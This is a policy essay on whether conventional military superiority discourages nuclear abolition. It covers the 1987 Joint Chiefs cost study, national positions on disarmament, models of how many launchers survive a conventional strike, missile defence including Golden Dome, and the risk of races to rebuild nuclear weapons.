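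The Joint Chiefs concluded in 1987 that they could hold down the risk or the cost of eliminating ballistic missiles, but not both. Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, sent Reagan their summary in *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles*. It put the extra cost at $388.1 billion, which was more than that year's American defence budget but would have been spent over about a decade.

| Part of the plan | Extra cost, billions of dollars |
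|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear forces, such as bombers and cruise missiles | 136.7 |
| Shorter-range nuclear forces | 2.7 |
| Defences against aircraft, submarines and missiles | 110.4 |
| Conventional forces | 138.3 |
| Total | 388.1 |

The conventional build-up included 10 large amphibious assault ships, 28 smaller landing ships, 65 landing hovercraft, 200 more refuelling aircraft and 7 radar aircraft for tracking ground forces. Most of this would have helped move American forces to a distant war and support them there. The Chiefs also assumed that allies should pay their share of the conventional burden but doubted, from past experience, that they would.

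Conventional forces made up only about 36 per cent of the Chiefs' estimate of what the missile plan would cost, although Savranskaya and Blanton write that the plan failed because of military opposition backed by huge estimates of extra conventional spending. Most of the rest would have paid for other nuclear weapons to replace the missiles, or for defences against Soviet bombers and cruise missiles. The Chiefs also described the conventional items as a hedge, which the United States would buy only if Soviet behaviour required it.

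The Joint Chiefs' method raised the total. Keel, the acting national security adviser, told Reagan in *Initial JCS Report on Eliminating Ballistic Missiles* that they interpreted "no increase in risk" to mean that American forces must be able to do as much damage to the Soviet Union as before. He warned that this standard would favour numerical measures and could overlook other improvements in deterrence. A planner who thought the threat of less damage was enough would have needed fewer new bombers.

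The Chiefs were also unsure whether a missile ban would make a conventional war more likely. Soviet leaders might be bolder if an American nuclear response took hours instead of minutes. But new air defences would limit the damage to the United States, which might make its threat to use nuclear weapons first more believable. The Chiefs called the overall effect "uncertain" and recommended deferring the ten-year goal in favour of a 50 per cent cut. When Senator Sam Nunn made their report public in January 1988, he said the Reykjavik offer could have posed serious national security problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iceland Offer Seen Leaving U.S. Vulnerable*.

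The study did not estimate the cost of abolishing all nuclear weapons. Abolition would have removed the need to buy new bombers for nuclear missions, but it would also have removed the remaining nuclear threat to a massed Soviet army. The conventional part of the bill would probably have been larger than $138.3 billion, but the Chiefs' figures are not enough to calculate how much larger.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Soviets were extremely unlikely to accept a ban on ballistic missiles alone, even though the Soviets had the stronger army, because it would have left both countries dependent on bombers and submarines. The Chiefs believed Americans were better at using these. American intelligence was less confident of this advantage. According to a covering note in Foreign Relations of the United States' *National Security Policy, 1985–1988*, Moscow would be better placed to exploit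 the ban than most people realised.

### Pakistan and India

Pakistan fits the argument most closely. India has a much larger army and military budget, and Pakistan, like NATO in the Cold War, refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first. A few months after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Pakistan proposed a "strategic restraint regime" that would combine nuclear restraint with a conventional balance and the settlement of disputes such as Kashmir. India rejected it. Pakistan has also regularly sponsored a UN resolution on regional conventional arms control, and India votes against it.

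Pakistan's policy before its 1998 tests fits this pattern less well. Its government repeatedly offered to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state if India did the same. The deal would have left Pakistan without a bomb while India still had stronger conventional forces. Either Pakistan's leaders feared India's nuclear weapons more than its army, or they made the offer because they knew India would refuse.

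India has weaker conventional forces than China but stronger ones than Pakistan, so abolition would hurt it against China and help it against Pakistan. The argument gives no way to predict which effect India's leaders would care about more. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2010 and cutting conventional forces to the minimum needed for defence. India's 2003 nuclear doctrine kept the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Perkovich and Acton count Manmohan Singh, a later prime minister, among the leaders who proposed practical steps towards it.

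A government risks little by making such statements while abolition remains remote. None of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India, has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Perkovich and Acton found that none of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers had even one employee working full-time on how to verifiably decommission its whole arsenal.

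### Israel, France and Britain

Israel has the strongest conventional forces in its region but keeps its nuclear weapons. It supports a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction in principle, but only after a lasting peace with its neighbours. Its current superiority is not enough reassurance, because it is a small country that might not survive losing one major war, and it cannot know what the conventional balance will be in thirty years. It also has reason to doubt inspections, since Iraq and Libya both ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

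France built its arsenal during the Cold War to deter a stronger state. It says that its weapons protect its vital interests against any form of attack by any state, so other countries' nuclear disarmament alone would not remove its reason for keeping them. James Acton writes in *Prospects of Engaging the United Kingdom and France in Nuclear Arms Control* (Arbatov, Acton and Dvorkin, 2014) that French officials did not try hard to hide their scepticism about abolition.

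Britain's nuclear force is similar to France's in size and structure, and the two countries belong to the same alliance, but British officials have been much warmer towards abolition. Acton attributes this mainly to France's history of repeated invasion and occupation, including within living memory, while nobody has invaded Britain for almost a thousand years. He thinks French views are probably closer to Russian than to British or American ones. If he is right, two states with similar conventional forces can judge the same risk very differently.

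| | Conventional position | Stated view of zero | Fit with the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO governments, 1986 | Weaker than the Warsaw Pact by their own count | Long-term goal, after correcting the imbalance | Good, except for Reagan at Reykjavik |
| Soviet Union, 1986 | Larger army in Europe | Abolition by 2000 | Good, though economic motives could also explain it |
| Pakistan | Weaker than India | Wanted conventional balance with nuclear restraint (1998) | Good, but its earlier treaty offer does not fit |
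| India | Weaker than China, stronger than Pakistan | In favour (1988, 2003) | No clear prediction |
| Israel | Strongest in its region | Only after regional peace | Poor, unless it fears future weakness |
| France | Strong in Europe, with allies | Sceptical (2014) | Partial |
| Britain | Similar to France | In favour in principle (2008, 2014) | Poor |

Some of these statements are old and may not reflect what each government would say in 2026. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has given European governments in particular a reason to reconsider.

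### Rival explanations

Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control expert writing with Acton and Dvorkin, lists many purposes that states give to nuclear weapons. One is to make up for conventional weakness by deterring a large conventional attack. Others include deterring nuclear attack, protecting allies, gaining status and having something to trade in negotiations.

Other states' nuclear weapons explain why a state would not disarm alone or first, but not why it would refuse a verified agreement under which everyone disarmed together. The best evidence on that question comes from states that say what else they would need before disarming. Pakistan's demand for a conventional balance and France's wish to deter any kind of attack both point to concerns that would remain even if other arsenals were eliminated.

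Poindexter thought that verifying a ban on ballistic missiles would be "child's play" compared with verifying the abolition of all nuclear weapons, and that a state with a secret stockpile could coerce the United States. Distrust of verification affects strong states as well as weak ones, so it can explain Israel's position, which conventional weakness cannot easily explain. It also explains the American retreat in 1955.

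North Korea's case cannot separate the effect of conventional weakness from that of concern for regime survival, because its leaders have reason to fear both invasion and overthrow. South Africa is a more useful case. It had the strongest army in its region when it dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, which fits the argument that conventional strength makes disarmament easier. But the threat was also receding as Cuban troops left nearby Angola, and the white minority government may have disarmed for a reason unrelated to the military balance, which was to avoid leaving the bomb to its successors.

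Britain and France are the best evidence that states keep nuclear weapons for status. In 2014 Arbatov and colleagues judged them more secure than any other nuclear-armed state because of their location in Western Europe and their NATO and European Union guarantees. Both still kept their weapons, so a conventional threat can hardly have been the main reason in those years, though either government could argue that it was insuring against a more dangerous future.

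The United States can be compared with itself over time, because many of its institutions and its fears about cheating stayed largely the same. In 1986, when American officials thought the Soviet army was stronger, they insisted on correcting the conventional imbalance before abolition. By 2007, American conventional forces were far ahead, and the appeal for abolition by Shultz and his co-authors set no such condition. The United States still kept thousands of warheads. The shift in conventional strength seems to have changed the conditions Americans attached to abolition much more than their government's willingness to carry it out.

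## Conventional strikes and missile defence against shrinking nuclear forces

Perkovich and Acton's case for low numbers of nuclear weapons depends on small arsenals surviving an attack. If non-nuclear strikes and missile defences could destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's weapons, the rival would be almost as exposed with fifty warheads as with none, and the stronger state would gain its advantage well before abolition.

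Non-nuclear weapons might also make such an attack easier to order. *Masters of the Air* (Plesch and Galileo, 2024) suggests that Western leaders who believed nuclear war was imminent could see a disarming conventional strike as the lesser evil. Specialists disagree sharply about whether such a strike could work.

### The steps of an attack

An attacker has to find each launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, get the weapon past the defences and do enough damage to prevent a launch. The launcher survives if any of these steps fails. The ratings in this table are rough judgements because nobody has attempted a full attack of this kind.

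| Target | Finding and tracking | Reaching | Destroying | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Easy | Hard if it is far inland | Hard | Too little damage, or the missile has already gone |
| Mobile launcher in the field | Very hard | Fairly hard | Easy | The attacker never finds it, or loses it again |
| Submarine in port | Easy | Fairly hard | Easy | The submarine has already sailed |
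| Bomber at its base | Easy | Fairly hard | Easy | The bomber has already taken off |

A missile silo is an underground tube of concrete and steel with an armoured door at ground level. It cannot move, so an attacker can work out its coordinates years in advance. But the Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile, flies at about the speed of an airliner and would need nearly two hours to cover its full range of 1,600 km. If the defender detected the attack, it could launch the missile in the silo before the Tomahawk arrived.

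A mobile missile launcher is a heavy vehicle with very little protection against a nearby explosion, and it is an easy target in its garrison. Once it has driven off and hidden, the attacker has to find it, and find it again if it moves while the weapon is in flight. Submarines and bombers are similarly vulnerable at their bases. Weapons aimed at fixed coordinates cannot hit a submarine on patrol, and destroying it would take a separate campaign by other submarines, ships and aircraft.

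*The Offense/Defense Problem* (Gormley, 2016) lists the support that precision weapons also need: accurate intelligence, careful planning of each mission, knowledge of the target's weak points, a way to check the damage, and a command system fast enough to act on all of this. A nuclear explosion is large enough that it can make up for poor aim or a slightly wrong location, but a conventional warhead that lands in the wrong place achieves nothing. An attack on a nuclear force would have to get hundreds of these details right almost simultaneously, because the first explosions would alert every other crew.

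### How many launchers would survive

A simple formula brings these steps together:

survivors = N × (1 − L × (1 − (1 − k)^s))

A state has N launchers, and the attacker has located a share L of them when its weapons arrive. The attacker fires s shots at each located launcher, and each shot has probability k of destroying it. A located launcher therefore survives with probability (1 − k)^s, while an unlocated launcher always survives.

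Suppose, using invented values, that an attacker locates 90 per cent of the launchers (L = 0.9) and fires two shots at each one it locates (s = 2), and that each shot has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target (k = 0.5). Each located launcher then has a 25 per cent chance of surviving. The attack destroys 67.5 per cent of the force, and 32.5 per cent survives.

Missile defence comes next. In 2009 the Obama administration capped the interceptors that protect the United States against long-range missiles at 30, instead of the 44 previously planned, but Washington later raised the number to 44. Suppose that the defender fires four at each incoming warhead, that four are always enough, and that each surviving launcher carries one warhead. The 44 interceptors then stop 11 warheads. (This and the next table round fractions down.)

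| Launchers before the attack | Never located | Located but missed | Total survivors | Warheads that get past the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 112 | 162 | 151 |
| 50 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The strike destroys the same share of each force, but the defence intercepts the same number of warheads regardless of the force's size. Eleven interceptions would stop about 7% of the retaliation from a country with 162 surviving missiles, and about two-thirds from a country with 16.

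The table probably overstates how well the smaller forces would survive, because it assumes that the attacker also gives up weapons as the list of targets shrinks. Two shots at each of 450 located launchers take 900 weapons. If the nuclear force falls to 50 launchers and the attacker keeps all 900 weapons, it can fire 20 at each of the 45 launchers it has located. Practically none of those would survive, and the interceptors can deal with the five it has not located. Lieber and Press (2017) make the same point without these figures, warning that arms control has been reducing the number of targets while engineers have been improving accuracy and sensors, and that the two trends together create vulnerabilities few people recognise.

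A state can protect itself best by making its launchers harder to find. In the next table, k stays at 0.5 and s at 2, and only L changes. The figures in brackets show how many warheads get past the defence.

| Share located (L) | 500 launchers | 50 launchers | 10 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 162 (151) | 16 (5) | 3 (0) |
| 0.6 | 275 (264) | 27 (16) | 5 (0) |
| 0.3 | 387 (376) | 38 (27) | 7 (0) |

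Hiding launchers protects them even from an attacker with weapons to spare, because extra weapons are no use against a launcher whose position is unknown. With 50 launchers and L at 0.3, at least 35 survive however many shots the attacker fires. But concealment is not enough for a country with only ten single-warhead missiles. The defence in this example could stop eleven warheads, so it could stop all ten even if the attacker had located none of the missiles. Such a country would need decoys, another way of delivering its warheads, or a limit on the other side's interceptors.

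All these results are averages, and an attacker facing possible nuclear retaliation would care about the worst case. If the launchers survive or are destroyed independently of one another, the chance of destroying all ten in the first table is only about 2 per cent. It rises to 35 per cent if the attacker has enough weapons to be certain of destroying every launcher it locates. But the attacker's 90 per cent chance of locating each launcher may come from a single intelligence breakthrough that has a 90 per cent chance of revealing them all. In that case, the same attacker's chance of destroying all ten is also 90 per cent. Neither side could easily know which case applied.

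The formula also leaves out the possibility that the target launches before the attack arrives. A government that doubts its force would survive may plan to fire on warning, in which case the strike would hit empty silos. Galileo argues in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* that the fear of losing weapons on the ground could create pressure to use them early in a crisis. Planning to fire on warning would also make false alarms like those of 1983 and 1995 much more dangerous.

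### The dispute over silos

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general who used to direct research on the mathematical modelling of nuclear planning, wrote that precision weapons threaten every part of Russia's nuclear force, including silos, mobile launchers, submarines at their bases and bombers. He added that the types of weapon needed and the vulnerability of each target would have to be studied. Gormley quoted the passage in 2009.

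A Russian news agency made a much less careful estimate in February 2008. It claimed that by 2012–2015 an American surprise attack, mainly with Tomahawks, could destroy 70 to 80 per cent of Russia's nuclear forces, and that missile defences could intercept the rest. Near the end of the Clinton administration, the American diplomat Strobe Talbott had learned in Moscow of calculations by Russian officials that the United States would be able to destroy 90 per cent of Russia's strategic arsenal, though those counted American nuclear weapons as well as conventional ones.

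Gormley called the expectation that Tomahawks could do this alone "the height of excessive imagination". The four converted US submarines could together carry at most 616 missiles, and fewer if some tubes held equipment for special forces. Each missile carried a 450 kg warhead, which he considered a pinprick against a hardened silo.

In his view, even a much faster weapon would struggle. The non-nuclear penetrator that the Pentagon studied for the Trident submarine missile had to strike a surface within two degrees of head-on. Russian silo covers are domes about 20 feet across and 5 feet high. A dome of that shape is part of a sphere with a radius of 12.5 feet, and its slope reaches two degrees about 5 inches from the centre, so a penetrator falling straight down would have to land within that distance.

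Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, reached almost the opposite conclusion by considering a different way of destroying the target. In Snyder's model, the warhead buries itself in the soil beside the silo before it explodes, and the shock travels through the ground. The missile inside rests on shock absorbers with limited room to move, so a strong enough jolt will wreck it without the warhead breaking through the silo's cover.

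Since the design of the shock absorbers is secret, Snyder could not directly calculate how hard a jolt the missile can take. He instead worked out how violently the ground would move in a nuclear explosion just strong enough to destroy the silo, and then how close a buried conventional explosion would have to be to have an equivalent effect. For a Tomahawk and a Russian or Chinese silo, that distance was about 6 metres from the silo's outer wall. Adding the silo's radius of 3 metres gives a lethal radius of 8.93 metres from its centre.

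The chance of a kill then depends on accuracy. The usual measure is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the shots land. The formula is

kill chance = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

With a CEP of 3 metres, the ratio is about 2.98 and its square about 8.9. Raising 0.5 to the power of 8.9 gives a 0.002 probability that the silo survives, so the missile has a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying it. The JASSM, a smaller air-launched American cruise missile, has a 92.1 per cent chance. By the same method, the 90-kiloton W76-1, a common American nuclear warhead, has an 89 per cent chance because it is much less accurate.

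Snyder's result is compatible with Gormley's geometry, since a direct hit on the cover is difficult. A 2015 Russian paper estimated that a Tomahawk with the same accuracy would have a 50 per cent chance of hitting a cover 3 metres in radius, so an attacker would need five missiles to be more than 95 per cent sure of a hit. The paper called the threat to silos illusory, and Dvorkin himself cited it approvingly in 2019. But Snyder's buried explosion works over an area roughly eight times as large as the cover, so an attacker might do better to aim beside the cover.

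Gormley and Snyder also assume different warheads. Gormley was writing about Tomahawks with blast or cluster warheads, whereas Snyder assumes one that can penetrate the earth. According to one of Snyder's sources, full-scale development of a penetrating Tomahawk was only about to start in 2020. So Gormley could have been right about the missiles of 2009 even if Snyder is right about newer ones.

Snyder's percentages should be treated with caution because they come from a model that nobody has tested against a real silo. The 3-metre accuracy is also a general American claim about guided weapons, and he doubts it is the right measure for cruise missiles. When he chose the least favourable value for the attacker wherever there was uncertainty, including a CEP of 4 metres, the chance fell to 80 per cent for the Tomahawk and 59 per cent for the JASSM. A layer of soil, a cage or extra shielding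 that slowed the missile might lower it further.

Above all, the figures cover only missiles that arrive. Suppose that 80 per cent of Tomahawks work and 60 per cent of those get past Russian air defences. Multiplying by Snyder's 99.8 per cent gives k = 0.48, close to the invented value of 0.5 used earlier. His work shows that silos may be much softer targets than most analysts assumed, but a planner would still have to account for reliability, air defences and warning.

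Faster weapons, such as hypersonic boost-glide weapons, would reduce warning time. A rocket accelerates these weapons to more than five times the speed of sound before they glide to the target. Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, found that they could destroy silos about as effectively as nuclear ballistic missiles if they were as accurate as their designers intend. The United States argued that New START did not limit such weapons because they do not follow a ballistic path for most of their flight. Sanchez points out that a later treaty with similar counting rules would leave the same gap.

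Accuracy matters because hypersonic weapons may carry little explosive. Snyder notes that an earlier American design for intercontinental range would have held only 68 to 91 kg, so it would probably have had to hit the silo directly. American officials have also described long-range prompt strike as a "niche" capability with a few weapons for selected targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2020). A few dozen weapons could threaten a much larger share of a force with twenty silos than of one with several hundred.

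### Mobile missiles and the problem of finding them

Russian writers who feared the Tomahawk thought it could hunt mobile launchers as well as hit silos. The latest version had a television camera and a satellite link, and could circle over an area for hours and switch to any of 16 stored targets or to new coordinates. Gormley replied that Russia had about 180 mobile missiles and that its crews were probably the most skilled in the world at hiding them, since the Soviet Union had first deployed mobile missiles of this general kind in 1976. An attacker with 616 Tomahawks would have more than three for every launcher, but these would raise s in the formula, while the difficulty is with L.

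Experience in Iraq supports Gormley. In the 1991 war the United States failed completely to stop Iraq's mobile missiles. It seems to have done better in 2003, but the evidence is anecdotal, and 33 Iraqi cruise missiles were still intact on the Faw peninsula after the war. American forces in 2003 also controlled the air and were overrunning the country on the ground, advantages they would not have deep inside Russia.

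China's launchers raise the same problem. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American constellation of radar satellites could continuously track the DF-31, a road-mobile missile, if Chinese crews took fairly simple countermeasures. He also found that the DF-31 was not guaranteed to survive a nuclear attack, because the United States had so many nuclear warheads. This second finding does not apply to conventional weapons, because a nuclear attacker can devastate the whole area where a launcher might be, while an attacker with conventional missiles has to know its exact location.

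Li's study is nearly twenty years old, and sensors and the software that searches their images have improved since then. Galileo writes that modern systems can detect road-mobile launchers. But detecting a launcher once is much easier than knowing where it is two hours later, when a cruise missile arrives. A hypersonic weapon that cut the flight to twenty minutes would therefore help an attacker more against mobile launchers than against silos.

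The balance between silos and mobile launchers can matter more than the total. Suppose a country has 25 of each, and an attacker locates all the silos but only 30 per cent of the mobile launchers. If the attacker fires two shots at each target it has located, with k = 0.5, about 6 silos and 19 mobile launchers survive. With enough weapons it can destroy every silo, but the 17 or 18 mobile launchers it has not located remain. A state that expects deep cuts and fears conventional attack therefore has good reason to give up its silos first and keep the missiles it can hide.

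### The attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, including one in eastern Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Its security service had smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near the runways. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters a few days later that the attack had hit as many as 20 and destroyed about 10 of them. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles, and shorter-range Tu-22M3s.

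The attack confirmed part of Dvorkin's list. Non-nuclear weapons destroyed nuclear-capable aircraft at their bases, even far from the border. Ukraine did not need conventional superiority to do this. It had no stealth bombers or hypersonic missiles, and it got around Russian air defences by launching the attack from inside Russia. Any country that parks bombers in the open, including the United States, runs a similar risk.

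The drones could not have done the same to the rest of the Russian force. Their small explosive charges would barely have damaged a silo door. The aircraft were parked at known bases, so the operation did not test whether anyone can track a mobile missile launcher through a forest. Ukraine also needed long preparation to smuggle in enough drones to attack a handful of bases. A disarming strike would need the same secrecy against many more targets, and most of Russia's nuclear missiles would have been ready to fire throughout.

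The attack is better evidence of Russia's careless basing than of what American precision strikes can do. Russia could reduce the danger to its bombers fairly cheaply by building shelters, moving aircraft around and guarding the roads near its bases. Bombers also matter less to Russia's survivable force than missiles do, because a country that expects a surprise attack already has to assume that it will lose any aircraft on the ground.

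### Could an attacker destroy the whole force at once?

Plesch and Galileo make the boldest recent claim for conventional weapons. They find "compelling – if not conclusive" evidence that the United States and its allies could destroy Russian and Chinese strategic nuclear forces with a non-nuclear first strike. Their study combines launch areas in Europe and East Asia, which analysts usually treat separately.

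They also point to Rapid Dragon, an American system that lets an unmodified cargo plane drop pallets of JASSM cruise missiles. A test off Norway in 2022 used a version of the missile with a range of about 1,000 km. Rapid Dragon could greatly increase the number of missiles in the first wave. But cargo planes are large and slow, so they would have to stay outside Russian and Chinese air defences, too far away for their missiles to reach silos deep inland.

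Plesch and Galileo reject four reasons for thinking that conventional weapons could not disarm a nuclear power. Their answers vary in strength:

- Analysts often consider cruise missiles too slow. Plesch and Galileo cite a 2009 Pentagon advisory report that saw nothing "unique or compelling" about striking within an hour. But that report dealt with what weapons the United States needed, and it gives no reason to think that Russian crews would wait while missiles flew towards them.
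- They argue that Russian and Chinese early-warning radars might not see stealthy missiles. This could be true of a few missiles, but hundreds are harder to hide, and Snyder also thinks a large attack would be far less likely to go unnoticed.
- They answer the claim that conventional warheads are too weak by pointing to direct hits and shock waves in the ground. Snyder's calculations give this considerable support.
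- They cite recent interceptions in Ukraine and the Middle East as evidence that defences could stop missiles fired in reply. Most of those interceptions involved shorter-range weapons, which are slower than intercontinental missiles and generally carry fewer decoys.

Shoemaker, an analyst who had worked on Chinese nuclear forces and on Russia, told Straight Arrow News in *US could eliminate Russia and China's nuclear capabilities in 2 hours* that the claim was extraordinary and that the report "does not hold up". This is an expert's judgement, not a technical refutation, but it is consistent with the problems with warning and mobile launchers. In his later essay, Galileo himself puts less weight on any proven ability to disarm Russia or China. He thinks the main change is that governments now see their forces as less likely to survive.

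American planners have described more modest aims. Acton's *Silver Bullet?* lists the missions that advocates had in mind for very fast conventional weapons: stopping a new nuclear state such as North Korea from using its arsenal, destroying anti-satellite weapons, breaking through defences that keep American forces out of a region, and killing terrorists. None of these is an attack on the Russian nuclear force. But a weapon that can find and destroy North Korean launchers could also help against a small Chinese force, and the missions against anti-satellite weapons and regional defences were aimed partly at China from the start.

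A conventional attack can be mistaken for a disarming strike even when nobody intends one. Galileo points out that China's conventional and nuclear missile units share some command networks and early-warning systems. If the United States attacked those networks to stop conventional missiles during a war over Taiwan, Beijing might think an attack on its nuclear weapons had begun.

Limits on American weapons alone would not remove the danger, because American allies are buying them too. Snyder lists Britain as an owner of the Tomahawk, with Australia, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands due to acquire it. Poland and Finland have the JASSM. RUSI's *Conventional Prompt Strike in European Military Power* argues that conventional missiles can now threaten hardened targets and targets that must be hit quickly, both of which once required aircraft or nuclear weapons. It treats such missiles as an emerging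 part of Europe's own forces. A Russian planner estimating s would have to count all of these weapons, as would a negotiator trying to limit it.

### Missile defence since the end of the ABM Treaty

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and since then no treaty has limited how many interceptors it can build. The Bush administration also began fielding missile defence equipment in two-year blocks without extensive flight testing first, and it never specified what the finished system would look like. Russian planners could see that the early system was weak, but they could not know how large it would become. Gormley, who dismissed the fear of Tomahawks, considered this open-endedness perhaps Russia's most legitimate concern.

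Dvorkin was not very worried about the near future. He estimated that until about 2015 Russian missiles would carry enough countermeasures to require as many as ten American interceptors for each warhead. At that rate, 44 interceptors would stop only four warheads, and a country with 16 surviving missiles could still deliver 12. He thought Russia's deterrent might be at risk later if the United States deployed weapons in space "on a massive scale".

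The ratio of warheads to interceptors could fall sharply if arsenals shrank while defences grew. When the two countries signed New START, Russia had nearly 50 warheads for every American interceptor. Gormley cites the physicist George Lewis, who extended American plans and found that the United States could have 600 or more interceptors with some ability against long-range missiles within 15 to 20 years, mostly on ships. If four interceptors were enough to stop each warhead, 600 could stop 150, and only 12 of the 162 missiles that survived in the 500-launcher example would get through. With Dvorkin's figure of ten interceptors per warhead, 102 would get through.

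The assumption of one warhead per launcher also favours the defence. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. If one such submarine escaped the first strike, 44 interceptors fired four per warhead would stop 11 warheads and let about 89 through. Deep cuts would weaken this advantage over missile defence, because a country with only 50 warheads would not want to put them all on one submarine.

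There is also little reason to think that four interceptors would always stop a warhead. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance, at least one would hit about 94 per cent of the time. But a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool the other three for the same reason. According to the War on the Rocks article, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades without demonstrating that it can intercept even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. The article predicts that the present ground-based system will remain unreliable for the next 15 years against anything more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures.

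Defences that stop ballistic missiles can still miss cruise missiles. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries intercepted all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged, but failed to detect or engage any Iraqi cruise missiles. A country worried about American interceptors could therefore move some of its few warheads to low-flying cruise missiles.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump's January 2025 order called for defending the United States against every kind of missile attack, including one by Russia or China. According to the War on the Rocks article, there is no prospect of stopping a major attack by either country in the foreseeable future, because the system would have to destroy hundreds or thousands of missiles or warheads among dozens of decoys. The article notes that some experts want to defend against smaller attacks instead, such as a "ragged retaliation", meaning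 whatever a country could still fire after a first strike had destroyed most of its force.

Golden Dome's first goals are limited. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would connect and deploy existing equipment to deter an attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike on America's leaders, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. That stage is due by 2028. A second, due in 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

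Golden Dome's cost depends on which version the United States builds. Guetlein estimates about $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office's $1.2 trillion estimate covers 20 years of a system that fully meets Trump's order. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026. Trump asked for another $18 billion for the 2027 financial year, and Guetlein warned in the summer that the effort would probably end without it, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

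Interceptors in orbit, the part of Golden Dome that would worry Dvorkin most, are also the least certain. They could attack missiles early in flight, in some cases before the missiles release their warheads and decoys, but no country has ever deployed them. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the interceptors alone could cost more than $700 billion and that Guetlein will not go ahead with them if he cannot keep the price acceptable. Twelve companies won contracts for prototypes in April 2026. The Pentagon has since dropped several firms, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition, while Lockheed Martin and Anduril remain. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned both the cost and the need.

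Golden Dome therefore adds little to the defences that a Russian or Chinese missile would face in 2026. But a government deciding whether to cut its force to 50 launchers would have to consider what the United States might deploy in the 2040s. Even if the current president cancelled space interceptors, no treaty would stop a later one from reviving them.

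## Conventional superiority in a race to rebuild nuclear weapons

Abolition would remove the silos and submarines that precision weapons threaten today, but those weapons could still be used against facilities for reconstitution, the rebuilding of nuclear weapons after their elimination. Former nuclear powers would keep scientists who understood bombs and a civilian industry that could make the material for them. In a serious crisis, two rivals might both begin reconstitution. The rival with stronger conventional forces could bomb the other's workshops while protecting its own, and might then be the only nuclear power in the world for several months.

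A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and a state can chemically separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, as Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation envoy, explains in *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?* (2010). Inspectors also could not easily prove that no weapons material was left over. In 2003 Japan, which has a modern nuclear industry, admitted that it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium from fifteen years' work at a pilot plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so the missing amount was enough for about 25. Such gaps often come from measurement errors, but an inspector cannot tell from the total whether plutonium was mismeasured or stolen.

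Perkovich and Acton reply that nothing can be disinvented, but states have successfully banned some inventions, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They would accept much stricter controls on reactors, enrichment plants and even uranium reserves in every country, so that others could detect rearmament. This is a good answer for peacetime, but a government that is losing a war has a far stronger motive to rebuild nuclear weapons than any government has to resume making the banned chemicals.

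### Schelling on war in a disarmed world

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, complained that advocates of abolition had not considered what would happen in a major war. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) argued that "having the bomb" is a matter of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States needed about five years to build its first two. India, which has already built nuclear weapons, might need a few weeks or less if it kept its people and supplies ready.

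Schelling thought that a responsible government would make sure it could get weapons material in a crisis, and would have to assume that its rivals had done the same. Once war looked likely, each would start rebuilding for fear that the others had already started. The first to finish could use its weapons on the enemy's rebuilding sites, or threaten to use them unless the enemy let in teams to dismantle its programme. It could also attack the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. A government that did any of this would see it as self-defence. Schelling therefore expected a disarmed world to be "a nervous world", with hair-trigger plans for rebuilding and lists of foreign nuclear facilities to destroy.

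Miles (2018), in *Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament*, compares a future war with the Second World War. Few people then understood that nuclear weapons were possible, yet the United States built and used them before the war ended. In a future war, everyone would already know that they work.

Schelling's argument applies even to two equal powers, since each would fear coming second in a race to rebuild. But when conventional forces are unequal, both sides can guess who is likely to come second, and the stronger side can start destroying the other's rebuilding sites before anyone has a nuclear weapon.

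Schelling mentioned one peaceful alternative to a race, in which the rivals would agree to rebuild small deterrent forces together, supervised by the inspectors who had been checking their disarmament. A state that expected to win the race would have little reason to agree.

### Weaponless deterrence

The opposing argument is that the ability to rebuild would itself prevent the race. A 1946 American government report proposed a similar safeguard. It would have spread internationally owned nuclear plants among the main powers, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize those on theirs and the first would gain nothing.

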